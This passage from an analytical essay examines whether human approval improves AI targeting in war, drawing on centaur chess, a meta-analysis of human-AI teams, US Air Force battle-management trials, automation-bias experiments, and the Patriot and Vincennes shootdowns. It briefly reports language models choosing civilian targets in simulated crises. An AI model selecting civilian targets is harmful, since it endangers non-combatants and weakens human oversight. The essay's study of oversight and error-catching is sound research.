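A trial could give two groups of officers the same proposals, some of them deliberately wrong. One group would see only the software's data, while the other would have more time and an independent source of information. If the better-equipped officers caught far more of the errors without rejecting many valid targets, Santoro would have little reason to limit them to monitoring the system. If they did only slightly better, people who hope to make human approval work through redesign would have to choose between certification and a ban.

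Supporters of certification should change their minds if weapons that beat officers on a test range lost that advantage in unfamiliar places. If the advantage lasted, opponents could still object on grounds of dignity or responsibility, but they could no longer argue that the machines would kill more of the wrong people than officers would.

Maoz's position would gain support if inspecting a model's internal workings let researchers predict errors that ordinary tests had missed. If inspection kept finding only what the tests had already found, the case for judging these systems by their behaviour would be stronger. Researchers could test Elish's claim about blame by counting, across many accident inquiries, how often the operator lost a job while the machine stayed in service unchanged.

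## Whether human and machine together outperform the better of the two

Human approval would be easy to defend if officers and machines reliably achieved synergy, meaning that they chose targets better together than either did alone. Augmentation is easier to achieve, because the pair only has to do better than the person. Suppose an analyst classifies 70 of 100 trucks correctly, the software 85, and the two together 80. The software has helped the analyst, but it would make fewer mistakes alone.

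### Centaur chess

The 2005 chess tournament that Work and the UK Ministry of Defence cited was a "freestyle" event on the website Playchess.com, open to any mixture of people and computers. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). Two versions of Hydra, a machine with specialised chess hardware, were eliminated early, one with 16 processors and the other with 32, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

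The two amateurs who won the Freestyle Chess Tournament ran four chess programs on three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* mentions grandmaster opponents rated 1,000 points above them on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. If neither side used a computer, the standard Elo formula would give the weaker player about 3 points in 1,000 games (1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) per game).

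The upset probably happened because the programs of 2005 were still wrong about some positions, and the four programs weren't all wrong about the same ones. When they disagreed, a person could choose between them or make them search further. The tournament therefore can't show how much the people contributed and how much the extra programs did. Showing that would have required a rival entry that used the same four programs and settled their disagreements by vote.

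Engines kept improving. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, a team running Hydra's hardware won the second freestyle tournament after a last-round fight with a German centaur team, though people may have steered that machine too. Some years later, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky considered it well established that even Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, would have no chance in a short match against a top engine. People had once hoped to improve on the best machine, but in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* he took up the more modest question of whether a grandmaster with a weaker engine could beat a stronger engine playing alone.

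As chess engines improve, the human partner has fewer mistakes to correct, and an override is more likely to replace a good move with a worse one. Similarly, better targeting software makes a veto harder to justify. It is unclear when strong players stopped improving on the engine's play. The eight tournaments in the main freestyle series, listed in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, took place between 2005 and 2008, before today's engines. They show that a human and a machine together can outperform either alone, but an army that cites them needs some reason to think its software is still at the stage chess programs had reached in 2005.

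### What 106 experiments found

Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

The size of the loss is given as Hedges' g, which puts results from different tasks on a common scale. For each result, the calculation is

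g = J × (average score of the combination − average score of the better member) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within the groups, and J is a small correction for the number of participants, about 0.98 with 20 people in each group. If s is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the human and machine together scored about 2.3 points below the better of the two alone. Researchers conventionally regard 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

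| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better member, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that required creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was the better member | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was the better member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
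| Combination against the human alone, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

The last row shows clear augmentation, so the combinations would have seemed successful if they had been compared only with unaided people. The gain in creation tasks may be due to chance, since its interval includes zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Approving a strike is a decision in this sense, because the commander chooses from a fixed set of options, while drawing up a plan of attack is closer to creation.

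The most important result for targeting is the contrast between the fourth and fifth rows. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

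The researchers think this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A rough calculation shows how much this judgment matters. It assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the combination is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. The published percentages then imply the following.

| Per 1,000 items | Fake reviews | Birds |
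|---|---|---|
| Both right | 402 | 591 |
| Only the AI right | 328 | 139 |
| Only the person right | 148 | 219 |
| Both wrong | 122 | 51 |
| Combination right | 690 | 900 |

For the reviews, either the person or the AI, but not both, was right in 476 cases. The combination was right in 288 of those (61%), while always following the AI would have been right in 328 (69%). The readers were right in the other 148, but they couldn't tell which cases those were. For the birds, only one of the two was right in 358 cases. The combination was right in 309 of those (86%), while always following the person would have been right in only 61%.

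The strike cell's analyst has the same difficulty. If the software is better than the analyst at recognising mortar teams, the analyst will improve on it only by knowing which of its proposals to doubt. The score of 0.94 beside the truck may not help much with that. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, did not significantly change how well human-AI combinations performed.

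They suspect that part of the problem was how the experiments divided the work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI had each worked out a complete answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average result of those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show that dividing the task works.

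### How far the average can be trusted

The overall loss doesn't depend on any one experiment. When the researchers left out each in turn, the average g stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They found no sign that journals had favoured results for or against synergy, but they did find signs that journals had favoured results showing augmentation, so the 0.64 may be too high.

Part of the loss may come from the method, because the researchers compared each combination with whichever of the human or the AI had the higher average score. When the two are about equally good, luck partly decides which scores higher, and this slightly biases the comparison against the combination. The bias could hardly explain a g of −0.54 where the AI was better, but it might account for some of the smaller overall loss.

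The results behind the average also varied widely. Almost 98% of the variation came from real differences between the experiments, and much of it remains unexplained. A commander therefore can't take −0.23 as a forecast for a particular cell. The figure is more useful as a reason to doubt the untested assumption that adding a person must help.

All of these experiments predate current models. More capable AI will outperform people at more tasks, which would make losses more common if the pattern of 2020 to 2023 holds. But Vaccaro points out in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people can draft, edit and rework material with generative AI in repeated rounds, whereas most of the experiments had them accept or overrule a finished answer. An officer who questions the software about the tubes in the truck might do better than one who sees only a score, or the software's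 answers might just make the same mistake more persuasive.

### From hotel reviews to targets

Few of the tasks in these experiments resembled an attack. The decision tasks included identifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). A wrong diagnosis can kill, but an enemy, unlike a disease, can study the software and change its appearance to avoid detection. The participants, who included doctors, students and people hired online for small jobs, also seldom had a source of information that the AI lacked, comparable to the second drone.

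These differences could help or harm the team. An enemy who learns to fool the software lowers its accuracy, perhaps until the analyst is the better member, and in that situation combinations outperformed either member alone. A second source of information could also make the analyst the better member, by raising the analyst's accuracy. Fatigue and time pressure make the analyst worse but don't affect the software. The same cell might therefore do better with an analyst in the farming valley, where irrigation pipes look like mortars, and worse with one in an empty desert, where the software is hardly ever wrong.

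Most of the experiments also used a single measure of accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that people may be worth keeping in a task that AI does more accurately on average, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. In decisions to kill, mistakenly striking a family is an error of this kind.

They also accept that augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to the machine. A government that requires human approval for reasons of dignity or responsibility has already rejected the machine-only option, so it needs to know whether the software helps its officers. The experiments suggest that it probably would, but they don't support the claim that the officers make the software more accurate.

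### The US Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has come closer to testing for synergy than the 18th Airborne Corps did. In its two-week trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers watch battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and build tools to help them. Crews then work through simulated combat with and without the tools. Most of the published results come from Air Force press releases, which are partly meant to promote the programme.

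The first sprint, in April 2025, concerned what actions were possible and permissible against a target or other object. Crews did one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell by a factor of seven and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The software's error rate was similar to the humans'. Because the crews always used their usual tools first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

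The second sprint, that July, tested how well crews and software chose a weapon for a target already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software took less than ten seconds to produce recommendations and offered 30 times as many options as crews without it, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander who spent one minute on each would need about five hours to read the solutions to a single problem.

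Many of those options might not be usable, since one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time. The Air Force says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the trials, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, a much smaller difference in quantity than the official one. He added that not all of the software's plans were workable. For example, it might choose a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. He concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check the plans.

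In the third sprint, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel drew up longer plans, such as an airstrike with all its supporting aircraft. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that evaluators judged 48% of their plans workable and tactically sound. The software took less than a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans workable and sound.

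That comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, only an hour to solve them, and unclassified data instead of the data they knew. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, parts of which the human participants forgot. The developers of the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that their software could use it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

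Even taken at face value, the 97% and 48% scores compare a machine with people, and Henley gives no score for the two working together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, so officers may well have improved them. But if a tool is right 97 times in 100, an officer can add at most three good plans. An officer who fixed all three bad plans but spoiled four good ones would make the team perform worse than the tool alone.

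In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three tasks in one experiment, with tools from different companies passing results to one another. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team could complete five or six taskings with the software in the time one had previously taken. Henley gives no figures for validity. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed, but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

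Validity matters more when the tools are linked, because mistakes accumulate. If each of three tools gave a valid answer 90% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected their mistakes, only about 73% of the finished plans would be valid. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint that again compared crews with and without the companies' tools, but the release gives no figures for either.

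| Sprint | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Errors similar to the software's | Errors similar to people's | No validity figure |
| July 2025 | Accuracy similar to the software's | Accuracy similar to people's; one tool 70% valid | No validity figure |
| September 2025 | 48% valid | 97% valid for the best tool | No validity figure |
| May 2026 | No validity figure | No validity figure | No validity figure |

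Only the last column bears on synergy. In 2025, evaluators assessed the software's answers in isolation, which is a rough machine-only comparison, but none of these releases describes a formal machine-only group or gives the accuracy of all three arrangements. The Air Force has good evidence that software makes its crews faster, but it has published much less on whether crews improve the software's plans, as Claude expected they would have to.

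These trials also used "valid" narrowly, to mean that a plan would work. In the second sprint the target was assumed to be correct, so a plan to kill four farmers laying pipe could count as valid if the weapon and route were right. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools tested in May 2026 did identify and categorise possible targets, so the results of that experiment may be more relevant when they appear.

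### A test with three groups

A better experiment would give the same scenes to officers alone, to software alone, and to officers working with the software. The scenes could be recordings from past operations in which investigators later established what was on the truck, mixed with staged ones that include decoys. The organisers would randomly assign officers to work alone or with the software, and give each group the information it would have in service. If officers normally hear from patrols by radio, they should in the test too, because access to that information is a main reason for having them.

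The scoring should count wrong strikes and missed targets separately. Suppose that 1,000 scenes contain 100 valid targets, and that the team strikes only when the officer and the software agree. The results might look like this, where W is again the penalty for a wrong strike and M the penalty for a missed target.

| Group | Wrong strikes | Missed targets | Accuracy | Total cost if W = 20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
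| Officers alone | 20 | 30 | 95.0% | 430M |
| Software alone | 25 | 10 | 96.5% | 510M |
| Officers with software | 5 | 35 | 96.0% | 135M |

The team is less accurate than the software, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis. But when errors are weighted by how bad they are, the team is easily the best of the three, and it remains better than the software as long as a wrong strike is more than 1.25 times as bad as a missed target. In practice, the reverse could happen. A team could be more accurate overall but kill more of the wrong people because officers approve proposals they would never have made themselves.

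The test would have to be large, because wrong strikes should be rare. A thousand scenes per group would be enough to distinguish 5 wrong strikes from 25. If better software cut wrong strikes to two per 1,000 scenes for the team and four for the software alone, each group would need about 12,000 scenes to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Air Force already puts crews through simulated battles with and without software, so it could start by adding a software-only group and harmless objects that could be mistaken for targets, such as trucks full of irrigation pipe.

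## Whether operators notice when the machine is wrong

An officer who reviews a machine's targets prevents wrong strikes only by noticing which proposals are wrong. The earlier calculations for the strike cell used an assumed rate at which the officer catches these errors. Several experiments give a rough idea of what that rate might be, though they tested civilians and cadets. Two accidents show how crews and automated systems have failed together in real operations.

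### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants practised five times, with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After their first answer, most received advice and could change their minds. The advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

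Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. The predicted probability of changing an answer after AI advice varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their explanation, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to doubt it.

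The expert end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

A more serious problem is that the measure counts all changed answers the same way, whether the person corrected an error or was misled, so the experts' 16% could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5, and so had good reason to take advice.

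### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

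The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Each person had five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in about 44% or 45% of all rounds, so counting both right and wrong advice gives roughly 520 AI-advised rounds for the cadets and 1,580 for the civilians. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%.

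Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same result. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI, it estimates that cadets were misled in 8.3% of these rounds and civilians in 18.2%. The cadets were therefore misled less than half as often as the civilians, but about twice as often as the 3.9% figure suggests.

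The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 229 rounds (44.4%) and civilians in 718 (45.1%), and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if only about 258 of the cadets' rounds contained correct advice, they would have rejected it 89% of the time. During practice, they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. At that rate, their initial answers would have been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds, and correct advice would have contradicted them in only 59. The count of 229 therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets gave the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer.

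So the 44% doesn't show that cadets distrust AI, and the similar figure for civilians doesn't show that the two groups are equally averse to it. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

The catch rate can be roughly estimated by using practice scores as a stand-in for how often people were right before the advice arrived.

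| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with wrong advice (half the total) | 258 | 796 |
| Right before the advice | 199 (77%) | 414 (52%) |
| Then switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Still right at the end | 179 (69%) | 271 (34%) |

The true figures are probably lower, because the practice rounds had no time limit. The cadets' advantage in the last row is 35 percentage points, and 25 of those existed before anyone received advice. They caught more of the AI's errors mainly because they were better at identifying aircraft, and only partly because they resisted bad advice. This supports Bainbridge's worry about operators who lose their skills, since an analyst who can no longer recognise a mortar will miss the software's errors even if they are sceptical of it.

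Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice better. The cadets had more background in AI, but in the statistical model that background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Selection could also explain the result, since West Point chooses its students and the cadets chose to take part. The cadets also responded more to how the adviser was described. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. It is sensible to rely more on a well-tested adviser, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

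The cadets were completing a short survey for a little course credit, under conditions very different from commanding a strike cell in combat. They also took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. Participants always answered before they saw the advice, but the cell's analyst sees the score from the start and may never form a separate opinion to compare with it. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as taking a missing flag as proof that there are no children at the farm gate.

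### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found people much easier to sway. Their participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, carried out simulated drone strikes after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then revise the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

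| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people reversed 65.1% of the answers that even a plain machine disputed in a text box. When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time and became more confident, although its agreement gave no indication that the answer was right.

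Whether this was automation bias is debatable, because the term covers mistakes that the available evidence could have prevented, and these participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. If someone is right 72% of the time and believes a partner is right more often, it makes sense to defer to the partner when they disagree, provided their mistakes are independent. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn otherwise. Their mistake was to trust an adviser without evidence that it was reliable. The strike cell could make the same mistake, because it seldom finds out which of its decisions were wrong.

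The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, which may be why so few followed wrong advice. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much the guide helped. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not copy military procedure and call for studies with trained personnel.

### Advisers to commanders

An adviser can also influence a commander when there is no agreed right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their judgment. When the adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, 28 of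 those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive.

The decisions in this experiment had no right or wrong answers, so it could not measure how often officers notice a machine's errors. But it suggests that a recommendation can change how officers weigh civilian lives even when it adds no facts about the situation.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now propose military plans in fluent prose. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three such models, all since superseded. All three models chose some civilian targets, with LLaMA 3.1 averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90. A human reviewer might have had plenty to catch, but no officers reviewed these choices, so the simulations don't measure how many a reviewer would catch.

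Studies of civilian tasks suggest that operators may notice few of a machine's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, with and without its help. One form of help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

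An armed force that tracked only overall accuracy would miss that decline. Suppose the strike cell's analyst judges 800 of 1,000 vehicles correctly without help, including 60 of the 100 that the software would get wrong. With the software's advice, the analyst might judge 880 correctly, including only 30 of those 100. The analyst would then be more accurate overall but would catch half as many of the software's mistakes.

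### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three people. Fox News reports that a Patriot battery also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response. Patriots appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the roughly 11 objects they shot down were friendly aircraft.

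The British aircraft, a Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Americans mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore had reason to think they were under attack. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame.

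Another cause was a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have replied to friendly radar with a signal identifying the aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the pilot and navigator to be working normally. The inquiry also criticised the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its firing doctrine and the training of its crews.

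The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, but it isn't clear that they ignored evidence against it. The missing signal would have seemed to confirm the computer's answer. FlightGlobal says the battery was also operating in "autonomous mode", which it connects with the battery's communications equipment. This probably means that the battery was cut off from other units, not that it fired without a person. If so, the crew were in much the same position as an analyst with only the phone record and the first drone's video, and greater scepticism might not have saved the Tornado.

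The Defense Science Board, an American advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's overall performance. SpaceNews reported that the panel concluded the system had been given too much autonomy and its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised the fact that the Patriot's radar data could not be combined with data from other sensors. Even with a greater role, operators would have needed something besides the Patriot's own data to judge by. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel found the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

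### USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. Their source is *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report that includes case studies of air-defence accidents.

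According to most accounts of the US Navy's own investigation, however, Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The system supplied largely correct data, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. If these accounts are right, the crew misread or misreported the data rather than rejecting a correct answer from the machine. Training people to trust software more would do little to prevent such a mistake.

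On either account, the ship already had information that could have saved the airliner. This counts against assuming that errors come from the machine and caution from the person. It also supports Fitts and his colleagues' suggestion that machines should monitor people. An automatic check might have stopped the crew from firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, at least until someone had looked again.

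### Why better software can lower the catch rate

People often check a system less when it is reliable, so improving the software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Summarizing work by Parasuraman and Manzey, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces such errors to how people divide their attention and notes that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to do.

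In the strike cell, comparing a proposal with the second drone's footage might take five minutes. If one proposal in ten is wrong, an analyst who checks them all will find an error about every 50 minutes. If one in 100 is wrong, finding an error will take more than eight hours, and the analyst comes to see checking as a waste of time. Rare errors are also harder to spot for an analyst who does check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who concluded that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

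Checking less can be reasonable, depending on how long a check takes and how much a missed error matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model reviewed financial figures that another had drafted. The reviewer's instructions said that looking up a figure took three minutes and that missing an error would lose ten hours. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 / 600 minutes). When the reviewer had the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, though not exactly as the theory predicted. The experiment did not test people, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

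By the same arithmetic, even very good software is worth checking before a strike. If an army would spend 1,000 hours of an analyst's time to prevent one wrong strike, a five-minute check that always found the error would be worthwhile whenever more than one proposal in 12,000 was wrong. The army should therefore want the analyst to keep checking long after experience has made the checks seem pointless.

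Better software can still reduce wrong strikes when the catch rate falls, depending on which changes more.

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Catch rate | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |

If the software's errors fall by half and the catch rate drops from 60% to 10%, the cell makes more wrong strikes than before. If the errors fall by nine-tenths, it makes far fewer, even if the analyst catches only 10% of them. Complacency is therefore no reason to keep software inaccurate. But an army that improves its software can't assume its reviewers will catch the same share of the remaining errors.

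The experiments with human participants probably understate this problem. Half of the advice in Holbrook's simulation was worthless disagreement, and wrong advice seems to have been about as common as right advice in the West Point experiment. No army would field software that unreliable, so its analysts would see errors much less often than the cadets did.

### Measuring the catch rate in service

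An armed force could measure the catch rate by adding proposals known to be wrong to an analyst's normal work, with an automatic block to stop anyone acting on them. The analysts would know that such tests happen, but not which proposals are tests. Some should contain evidence of the error, such as footage of irrigation pipes, and others should give no clue, because only the first kind tests the analyst's attention. The force would also need to include targets known to be valid, to see how many the analysts wrongly reject. To test for omissions, it could remove a warning that the software would normally give, such as one about children, and see whether anyone notices them.

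The most important variable to test is how rare the errors are. One group of analysts might receive one wrong proposal in every 10, and a second group one in every 100. The test would run for weeks instead of the few minutes that most experiments last. If both groups caught about the same share of errors, better software would not be making reviewers complacent. If the second group caught a much smaller share, the force would know that its reviewers become less useful as the software improves, and could change how they work.

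Such a trial is feasible but large. If the true catch rate is near 60%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 92 wrong proposals. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, analysts would have to review 9,200 proposals, which would take one analyst 460 days at 20 a day. Twenty analysts could do it in 23 days. The trial should include night shifts and the busiest periods, because testing only the most alert analysts, or only on quiet days, would overstate the catch rate.

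## Whether war leaves time for a human decision

A five-minute check can prevent a wrong strike only if the analyst has time to do it. American targeting doctrine now suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief argues that people can still formally approve strikes when the number of targets and the pace of fighting have made their approval meaningless.

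A shortage of time can mean several things. A missile may arrive before anyone can react. A headquarters may have more targets than its staff can examine. Or a drone may lose its radio link, so that its operator can decide to call off the attack but can't transmit the order. A good reason to do without human approval in one of these situations may not apply in another, because an armed force can't slow an enemy's missile but can usually postpone its own strike on a building.

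### Seconds to stop a missile

An air-defence crew can't spend the whole of a missile's flight deciding, because their interceptor needs time to reach it. If radar detects the weapon at distance D, the weapon flies at speed v, and the interceptor needs t seconds to get to it, then

time to decide = D / v − t.

Suppose radar detects a missile 40 km away, flying at 1,000 metres per second, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to stop it. The missile will arrive in 40 seconds, so the crew have 20 seconds to decide. If the radar instead detects slow attack drones 30 km away, flying at 50 metres per second, and each interceptor needs three minutes, the drones will arrive in ten minutes and the crew have seven minutes to decide. If many weapons arrive together, the crew have to divide that time among them.

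| Attack | Time to decide | One officer | Ten officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Ten missiles | 20 seconds | 2 seconds each | 20 seconds each |
| 50 slow drones | 7 minutes | 8.4 seconds each | 84 seconds each |

More officers can divide up the work, which helps against the drones, but each officer would still have at most 20 seconds to consider a missile. Only earlier detection or a faster interceptor would extend that time.

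Software can also save time without taking over the decision. Russia regularly attacks Ukraine with large groups of Shahed drones, and a pilot who steers each interceptor by hand can stop only a few of them. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor that recognises a Shahed and homes in on it by itself. In the example above, a pilot who flies each interceptor for three minutes could stop three drones before the rest arrived. An operator who takes ten seconds to select each target and leaves the flying to software could launch 42 interceptors in the seven minutes available.

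Accounts differ on whether Ukraine still leaves that selection to a person. According to Outlook India, the Ukrainian defence ministry said in June 2026 that the operator of its new interceptors chooses the target and gives the command to engage. The Cipher Brief article says that another interceptor, the Octopus, is designed to work without a person approving each interception. But 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer of such systems, says the rules still require a person to confirm the attack. These accounts may concern different interceptors, or some may describe what a system can do and others what its users are allowed to do with it.

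The Cipher Brief article argues that requiring human approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This is plausible, because destroying an uncrewed drone kills nobody directly, while letting it through may kill many people. The main danger is shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake, as a Patriot battery did to a Tornado in 2003. A defender can reduce that danger in advance by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area where the interceptors operate.

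Defences can fail because nobody detects an incoming weapon, rather than because approval is slow, and removing the human approver makes no difference in those cases. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that American and allied forces intercepted most of the weapons Iran fired in that wave, but nobody detected this drone.

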